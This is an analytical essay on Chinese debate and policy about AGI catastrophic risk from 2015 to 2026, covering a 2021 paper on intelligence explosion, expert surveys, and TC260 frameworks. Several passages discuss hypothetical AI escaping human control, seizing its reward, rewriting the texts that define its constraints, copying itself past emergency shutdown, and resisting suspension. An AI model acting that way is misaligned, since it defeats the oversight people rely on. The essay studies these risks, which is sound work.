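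g + kg + k²g + k³g + …

If k is below 1, this adds up to g/(1 − k), however many improvements follow. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The first improvement in the table is 10 percent.

| Number of improvements | Total gain if k = 0.5 | Total gain if k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 15% | 21% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 33.1% |
| 10 | just under 20% | about 159% |
| 50 | just under 20% | about 11,600% |

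The two cases start with the same improvement, so an AI's first step alone cannot show which of them it will follow.

Liu and colleagues write that a self-improved AGI will develop more efficiently in later stages. This in effect assumes a high k, but they give no evidence for one. k could be low if the machine finds the easy improvements first or if each new step needs more chips and longer experiments, and high if the machine gets better at finding improvements faster than they become harder to find. It could also change as the machine improves.

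Even with k below 1, the machine might improve enough to outwit people. At k = 0.99, the gain stops at 1,000 percent, which would leave the machine with eleven times its original ability.

The calculation also leaves out time, and the paper doesn't estimate how quickly the improvements would come. If k is 1.1 and each improvement takes a year, people have ten years to react before the machine is about two and a half times as able. If the first improvement takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all 50 fit into less than two years.

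### Why should the default be catastrophic?

Even if the explosion happens, the paper doesn't show that catastrophe would follow. Liu and colleagues first say it would be hard to judge whether a superior AI must keep obeying. Later they call its possible betrayal a "reasonable conjecture" (合理猜想). By the conclusion, they call disaster inevitable (必然) and even "certain" (确定性). They add no evidence between these passages to justify moving from doubt about whether a machine will obey to certainty that it won't.

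The missing reasons are in Bostrom's book. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays them out as three claims: a superintelligence would have the means to control all the resources on earth, high ability does not determine what goals a system has, and almost any goal gives a system reason to acquire as many physical resources as it can.

A machine whose only goal was to forecast the weather as accurately as possible would not aim to hurt anyone, but more sensors, computers and electricity would always improve its forecasts a little. If it were powerful enough to take them, it would have a reason to compete with people for land and energy. Adding these claims to the paper's argument supplies the fourth and fifth steps.

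They still do not make the outcome inevitable. In Betz's summary, Bostrom calls catastrophe a "plausible" default outcome. The paper's last paragraphs closely follow a passage in which Bostrom supposes that people suspect such a default and asks whether they could avoid it. The Oxford Martin School (2014) presented Bostrom's book with the same questions, about engineering the "initial conditions" of an intelligence explosion and achieving a "controlled detonation". The paper instead treats the default as certain and advises humanity to design a controlled intelligence explosion and set the necessary initial conditions.

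The sentence is conditional. The paper does not predict an explosion, and "default" means the outcome if people do nothing special to prevent it. The most defensible reading is that nobody should start such a process and hope for the best, which requires only that catastrophe be reasonably likely. But that reading makes the warning less informative. Developers already work hard to make their systems behave, and the paper doesn't say how much of this work would be enough to avoid the default outcome.

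The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought Bostrom had exaggerated the difficulty of making an AI behave morally. *Superintelligence 20*, a set of notes for an online reading group, quotes him at length. Davis argues that an AI clever enough to manipulate people must understand human morality, and he does not see what would then be technically hard about making it follow that morality. He suggests naming a group of admirable dead people and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

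Davis is right that understanding would probably come with ability, but the machine also needs a motive to comply. A tax lawyer who understands perfectly what a law was meant to achieve may still look for a way around it. One member of the reading group pointed out that if the instruction identified the dead people by the books that describe them, the AI could rewrite the books.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues instead that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would confer, including easier ways to create dangerous technologies, whether or not it ever escapes control. This argument doesn't depend on the disputed fourth step, since an obedient machine could help a murderous owner. It also implies that the 2021 paper's main remedies would not be enough, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants could be the most dangerous kind if the user wants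 to make a weapon.

Researchers still defend the claim that the default outcome is catastrophic, and some draw more drastic conclusions from it. The *Summary* (2026) of work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. MIRI's researchers find an unacceptably high level of catastrophic harm in all but one. In the exception, humanity builds an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and probably uses it. Liu and colleagues never suggest stopping AI development, though their premises would support at least delaying it until someone had solved the problem of motives.

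### Consciousness, meta-learning and brain emulation

Logogram calls the paper "rather meandering" and criticises its use of "consciousness" in particular. When discussing risks, the authors say consciousness is what lets an AGI escape human control, but when discussing research, they want an AGI to develop it as humans do. Logogram suggests that they use the word first for something like an AGI's awareness of its own situation and ability to scheme, and then for the mental structure that lets people learn from few examples.

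The Chinese text uses the same term, 自主意识, in both places, so the inconsistency does not come from the translation. The best defence of the paper is to read the term as something close to "autonomy". Its position could then be consistent, because the quality that makes an AGI useful would also make it hard to control, much as Zhang Bo believed that intelligence requires some freedom. But the paper never says this, and it recommends developing the quality without explaining how engineers would limit it.

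The second criticism concerns meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn. A program might, for example, practise on the letters of 40 alphabets until it can learn a new alphabet from a few examples. Liu and colleagues expect meta-learning to make models easier to interpret. Logogram objects that a general learning mechanism might well be more abstract than a special-purpose one, and so harder to understand.

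The Chinese wording can be read as a somewhat better argument. The paper proposes to improve interpretability by simulating human learning mathematically, so the aim may have been to understand the process of learning, even if its results remained obscure. But engineers already know the exact rule by which an ordinary neural network adjusts itself, and they have not been able to work out from it what the finished network has learned.

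Logogram's third complaint is about how to give an AGI human values. The paper first recommends evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep those that score well. The next paragraph says that copying the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult, and turns to whole-brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a brain. Logogram thinks the paper suddenly retreats to emulation as the only way to do it.

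The text is more coherent on this point than Logogram allows. In Chinese, the authors say only that evolutionary algorithms "may be one of" the feasible routes. They restrict only the human mechanism for acquiring values to emulation, because that mechanism is adapted to the human brain. *Superintelligence 20* lists evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning and human-style acquisition of values as separate options in Bostrom's chapter. The Chinese authors condensed these options into two paragraphs without keeping them separate, so they appear to change their minds when they are listing alternatives.

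The 2021 paper also leaves out Bostrom's doubts about the first two methods, evolutionary selection and reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm needs a scoring function that can tell good values from bad ones, and anyone who could write that function would already have solved most of the problem. Reinforcement learning trains a system to collect reward, and a sufficiently capable system might seize control of the reward itself.

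Emulation at least begins with a mind that has human values, and the idea follows naturally from the 2021 paper's expectation that AGI would come from copying the brain. The paper acknowledges that emulation would require scanning a brain, translating the scan into a working model and running the simulation, with very high-performance microscopes and supercomputers. A later assessment, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, judges the safety case for emulation weak, partly because emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than other AI. A faithful copy of a person would include that person's vanity and ambition, and nobody knows how those traits would change in a mind that could redesign itself.

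## How much attention did extreme risk receive, and did it reach policy?

Later observers agree with the engineers of 2021 that AGI safety had received little attention in China, though they differ on when concern began to spread.

An October 2023 review by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, found that some leading experts had voiced worries about advanced AI as early as 2016, but that they were exceptions. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, though neither of China's two main AI conferences gave it a separate session at that stage. Sheehan also dates concern among elite scientists to about 2020, when Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, began to mention safety in public talks. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace it slightly further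 back, to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

The dates differ mainly because they refer to different people. Huang Tiejun wrote about a superbrain in 2015, but Sheehan asks whether a good number of the scientists whom officials consult were worried, which took longer to happen. *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024) quotes Sheehan's recollection that in 2022 people sometimes raised extreme risk in private, but it still had no place in mainstream policy discussion and little in technical research.

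### Collecting worried statements

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin compiled public statements about extreme risk by Chinese and American experts and officials. For China, they began by searching for 通用人工智能, one of the two Chinese terms for AGI, and added terms they came across, such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They favoured officials, senior academics and people likely to advise the government. They looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security, and say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely such risks are.

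A collection made this way can show that some influential people were worried, but not how many. William Wang's 2015 article, which called the singularity junk science, would not have qualified. Wasil and Durgin don't list 强人工智能, "strong AI", among their search terms, so they could easily have missed the exchange between Zhou Zhihua and Huang. Their first term, 通用人工智能, also brings in texts on other subjects. According to a translator's note from CSET, Chinese writers usually use it to mean a broadly capable AI rather than one that resembles human cognition.

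Wasil and Durgin quote seven Chinese statements on safety and security. Three come from a single TC260 document of 2024, and two of these are about illegal or politically forbidden content. Only two of the seven date from before ChatGPT: Fang Binxing's warning about machines that defend their "right to survive", and the 2021 paper on AGI. The statements support Wasil and Durgin's cautious conclusion that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars worried about existential risk, but they are very little evidence of what the other scholars thought.

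### What surveys found

Zeng and Sun put the question to a larger group between May and July 2021, using an online questionnaire that they also shared on the messaging service WeChat. They received 1,032 valid responses. About 29 percent of respondents were AI researchers or developers, 27 percent worked in other natural sciences, 5 percent were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other occupations. Zeng and Sun defined "strong AI" as human-level AI or superintelligence, without mentioning consciousness.

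Of these respondents, 68.41 percent thought strong AI posed an existential risk to humans, and 77.13 percent thought people should develop it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent held both views. The views are compatible, since people can support something they consider dangerous if they also expect it to bring large benefits. Many respondents expected great gains in productivity, and about 69 percent thought strong AI could live in harmony with people.

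The sample included 63 experts with honours from professional societies or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. They were slightly more likely than the others to be worried (72.13 percent) and to favour development (79.03 percent). Few of them thought the matter urgent. Only 4.84 percent, or about three people, expected autonomous AI to reach the human level by 2030.

The result on existential risk is weaker than it looks. Respondents said only whether there was a risk, so someone who saw a one-in-a-million chance could have answered yes. People who fill in a questionnaire from an AI ethics centre are also likely to be interested in the subject already.

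Zeng and Sun's comparison with foreign forecasts is unsound. They report that 89.08 percent of respondents chose a date up to and including "after 2120", and infer that Chinese experts expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign experts, whose 90 percent mark fell around 2109. But "after 2120" is open-ended, so the figure shows only that about 11 percent chose no date, probably because they thought strong AI would never arrive.

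Students gave a very different answer three years later, when Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 of them at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Only 17.32 percent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 63.71 percent were not. The students ranked misaligned AI last among likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults had also put AI last in a similar survey, so this ranking is not unique to China. When the students ranked only the dangers of AI, existential risk received the second-most first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

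Respondents in 2021 said whether strong AI would be dangerous if it existed, while a different group in 2024 said how worried they were. The drop from 68 to 17 percent therefore does not mean that Chinese fears collapsed after ChatGPT. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compares 60 Chinese and 52 German participants. On average, the Chinese participants rated the risk of AI escaping human control at 6.7 percent and the Germans at 70.4 percent, but these groups are too small to represent the two countries.

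Opinion on what to do was more consistent. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports the views of 566 people in China a week later. About 33 percent supported a pause of some kind, 31 percent opposed it and 30 percent thought it would have no effect. But 91 percent wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. Students in the 2024 survey also supported regulation (85 percent) more often than a pause (35 percent).

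Corvino and Li warn that people in authoritarian countries may give the answer they think is safe, and their respondents had to supply a WeChat ID to be paid. This could have inflated support for government regulation, but it is less clear which answer about human extinction a cautious student would have considered safe.

### Did the experts mean what they said?

The articles of Huang, Zhou Zhihua and Wang Yanyu show that there was a Chinese debate about AI's risks, though some foreigners doubted it. According to Logogram, the American defence analyst Thomas Mahnken told a congressional hearing in 2025 that he suspected China had "no parallel conversation" on the subject. It is much harder to tell how far the participants believed what they said than to show that the debate took place.

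Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party in public, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But Logogram points out that experts have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not settled, and human extinction by AI was such a question for most of this period. Prestige is another possible motive, since warning about superintelligence lets a scientist join an international circle of supposedly far-sighted people. Logogram thinks this motive is more likely when someone's interest is recent and shallow.

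Logogram rejects the theory that the warnings were propaganda meant to make foreigners think China was careful. Most of the statements it examined were in Chinese, appeared on Chinese platforms, and were not promoted abroad. This argument is strong when applied to speeches to Chinese audiences, but weaker for joint declarations with foreign scientists, which the signatories want foreigners to read.

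Long commitment and substantial investment are better evidence of sincerity than strong words. Huang had been writing about the subject for eight years when he signed the 2023 pause letter. He later said that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp, which is hard to reconcile with a pause. Zhou Bowen, who heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, came to the subject later, but his laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing models for dangerous abilities, which would be an expensive way to feign concern.

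Singer and colleagues think the leading experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government supports them mostly because it wants to take part in international discussions.

Readers who don't knowChinese are further limited to what someone chose to translate. Wasil and Durgin used existing English translations where they could, which makes the same sentences more likely to recirculate. The 2021 paper's sentence about a catastrophic default, for example, appears both in their collection and in Sheehan's article. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and the title of its selection, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), shows that it was looking for encouraging statements. Analysts who study censorship or military competition have reason to translate different texts.

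### Human control as a principle, 2019 to 2021

The national committee on AI governance, which advises the science ministry, issued its eight principles in June 2019. The last is to continue research on the potential risks of more advanced future AI, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits society. It does not name AGI or superintelligence, unlike a very similar principle in the Beijing AI Principles, issued a month earlier. Zeng Yi helped with the Beijing text and is a member of the national committee, which probably helps explain the resemblance.

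Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads CISS at Tsinghua, also directed work on a set of AI principles in 2019. According to Singer and colleagues, the principles included the idea that AI should be "safe/secure and controllable". As Sheehan notes, senior leaders had used similar phrases for years, apparently with national security and sovereign control in mind.

In September 2021 the national committee, chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan calls this the first hint that specific concerns about the most advanced AI had entered policy. Under the rest of the clause, people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with an AI system and stop the system at any time. These protections would be as useful with an ordinary chatbot as with a superintelligence.

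The 2021 paper on AGI was not necessarily the source of the norms, though they appeared three months after it. Human control was already one of the Asilomar Principles, which TC260 had summarised in 2019. The norms were also non-binding and came from a single ministry.

Binding rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, took effect for recommendation software in March 2022 and for forged images and voices in January 2023. Companies had to assess the *anquan* of their algorithms, but Sheehan explains that the rules were meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. Before ChatGPT, extreme risk had reached policy only as a general principle that no company had to follow.

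### What changed after ChatGPT

Chinese discussion of AI safety grew quickly in the first half of 2023. In October, Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to always remain under human control. The wording was almost identical to that of the 2021 norm, which came from one ministry's advisers. A few weeks later, at the British summit on AI safety, China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Sheehan points out that the declaration imposed no new requirements and that Chinese officials were afraid of being left out of international rule-making.

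This concern reached policy in TC260's 2024 safety requirements for generative AI, but only in general terms. In Wasil and Durgin's translation, companies must pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious with AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It would be hard for an inspector to check whether a company has been cautious. The rules on forbidden content are far more precise, and inspectors can check whether companies apply them. For example, a company must suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

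In July 2024, the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee that sets economic and social policy for five years, called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan told Colville that no earlier policy document at that level had referred directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety. The clause appears near passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological threats, and the plenum dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan concludes that the Party meant large-scale threats to the public.

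That is the best reading of the clause's position, but the official commentaries interpret the clause differently. One explainer listed AI's risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". The State Council had named all three in its 2017 plan, so on this account the Party was repeating an old list. In a later *People's Daily* article, a senior official from Jiangsu province called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable. Neither commentary mentioned extinction.

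The Politburo held its second study session on AI in April 2025. The official report referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo at the session, warned in a public speech that July that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). His warning came closer to the top leadership than earlier ones had, but the speech doesn't show what he told the Politburo in April.

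### The 2025 framework and the 2018 list

TC260 published its first AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) counts nearly thirty risks in the second version. The table compares some of them with CAICT's 2018 categories.

| Subject | CAICT, 2018 | TC260, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Online content | A category of its own, "information security" | Still a central concern |
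| Work | Structural unemployment | A large fall in demand for traditional labour |
| Effects on people | Damage to ethics and personal safety | Weaker independent learning and creativity; emotional dependence on AI |
| Shared software | Weaknesses in learning frameworks | Flaws that spread from open models; criminals who train malicious models |
| Weapons | Military uses of AI | Terrorists who learn about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons |
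| Loss of control | No category | A call for human control at critical stages, with emergency shutdown |

The last row of the table shows the largest change. An appendix to the 2025 framework puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI, and the suggested remedies include "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, though an emergency switch would not help against a system that had already copied itself elsewhere. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in a Chinese commentary that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations.

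TC260 also proposed grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, what they are used for and how widely. Greater intelligence would presumably be a reason for stricter treatment under this scheme, whereas in 2018 CAICT had expected more general AI to have fewer faults.

The framework is not binding, but it may lead to binding rules. In January 2025 TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry out the first version, and some of those standards, which cover labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after the second version appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer infer from this that the framework is mainly for Chinese readers, even though TC260 also published it in English.

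A list of thirty risks has room for almost anything, so it is a poor measure of priorities. Sheehan and Singer expect control of political content to remain the main purpose of binding rules. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) cites research that found more and more political requirements in Chinese technical standards for generative AI. Other official texts of 2025 gave extreme risk little space. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that new guidelines for AI emergencies mentioned the risks of the most advanced models only briefly, and that a clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal duties.

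### A safety institute for foreign visitors

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. It describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing academy, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT. Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu all helped build it.

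A document from the launch proposes early warning for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version contains the same phrase, so the organisers did not add it only for foreign readers. They did change the word order of the name, putting "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese.

Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had its own staff or budget, or that it tested models itself, though several of its members do. The British institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's website appeared to exist only in English. All this fits their view that the association's main job is to represent China abroad.

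The association also gave its name to a set of voluntary safety commitments, drawn up through an industry alliance and signed by seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the organisers renewed and slightly expanded these in July 2025, but DeepSeek did not take part. None of the Chinese companies that had signed separate international commitments, agreed in Seoul in 2024, had fulfilled them, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

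### Is there proof of influence?

Policy documents increasingly resembled what Chinese scholars had been writing, and some of the same people worked on both, but this doesn't prove that the scholars' work caused the change. Better evidence would be a drafter's account of where a clause came from, or a policy idea that had appeared in only one earlier text. Sheehan, who has studied the process closely, told Colville that the scientists' influence on the top leadership has to be inferred from circumstantial evidence.

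Shared wording is weak evidence of influence on policy because much of it had a common foreign source. "Human control" could have come from Asilomar, from the Beijing principles or from the everyday idea that machines should obey people. The policy texts also borrow from one another. TC260 says it wrote its first framework to carry out Xi's 2023 initiative. Nothing in the published accounts shows that officials took up the more distinctive Chinese ideas, such as Wang Yanyu's science of machine risk or the 2021 paper's plan for a "value network".

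Some of the same people worked on both research and policy, which shows that the experts had access to policymakers. Xue chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and in October 2023 he and Yao co-wrote an international paper that warned of human extinction. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, with Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair. But officials may have chosen such people for their scientific standing rather than their views on catastrophe. Gao Wen, for example, lectured the Politburo in 2018, three years before he co-wrote the paper on AGI. Leaders can also influence experts, who may speak more freely about a danger once leaders have shown that the subject is acceptable.

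The release of ChatGPT explains the timing of the policy change better than the Chinese literature does. Scholars had been publishing warnings since 2015, but policy hardly changed for seven years. It changed within a year of ChatGPT's release, as did policy in Britain and the United States, where officials were unlikely to have read Huang or Wang. Using ChatGPT themselves probably persuaded more officials than any article did.

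Foreign summits best explain why the association was created. Interest in a Chinese institute became visible in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at the Beijing academy's conference responded warmly to remarks by the American physicist Max Tegmark. By then Britain and the United States already had institutes, and China needed a body that could talk to them.

Under these explanations, the earlier writers still had some influence, though a smaller one. When leaders wanted advice in 2023, China already had Chinese terms for discussing loss of control and scientists who had thought about it. China would probably have gone to Bletchley without the earlier writers, but it is much less likely that a Chinese body would have written "existential risks" into its founding proposals.

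### Where Chinese experts stand in 2026

Extreme risk is now a normal subject for Chinese experts and officials, but they disagree about how urgent it is. At the 2024 Shanghai conference, Gao called AGI distant, while Yao said of humanity, "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng argues that safety should come first in work on superintelligence. His interviewer was a commentator from the *People's Daily*, which suggests that the Party's press does not object to the topic. CAICT wrote in January, however, that machines smarter than people are far off.

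Concordia AI published the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* in July, and it also tests advanced models. In May it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, and by August its risk scores had risen severalfold. Officials were also paying attention. Xi attended the Shanghai conference for the first time in July. In September, Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had brought up the risks of loss of control and of AI in biology, and that TC260 had issued a third version of its framework.

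Philosophers have returned to questions that Zhao Tingyang raised in 2018. In July 2026, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published a report, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* ("Changing risks and ethical responses in the age of superintelligence"). Its expert advisers include Fan Kefeng of CESI. Yang and colleagues argue that most work on AI risk wrongly treats AI as a tool that develops continuously and fits into neat levels. They separate "empirical" risks, such as false information, misuse and deception, from "ontological" risk (存在论风险), which they associate with superintelligence.

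Ontological risk here means a change in how people exist and relate to one another, which humanity could survive. The Chinese term closely resembles 生存风险, the usual term for existential risk, so a careless translator could easily mistake a report about human relationships for one about extinction.

Their main example is an American man who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in 2025 and killed himself two months later. They argue that the danger grew out of the relationship, so nobody could have measured it in advance as the probability of a fault. But the case involves an ordinary chatbot, which undermines their claim that this kind of risk is specific to superintelligence and suggests that it already exists.

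Yang and colleagues propose that people and machines make ethical contracts. Software would watch for conflicts between them, suspend any disputed action and leave the decision to human discussion. This could work well for a system that accepts being suspended, but Yang and colleagues define superintelligence as self-aware, able to preserve itself and acting on its own initiative. Such a machine would need a reason to keep the contract, and the engineers of 2021 had left that problem of motives unsolved.
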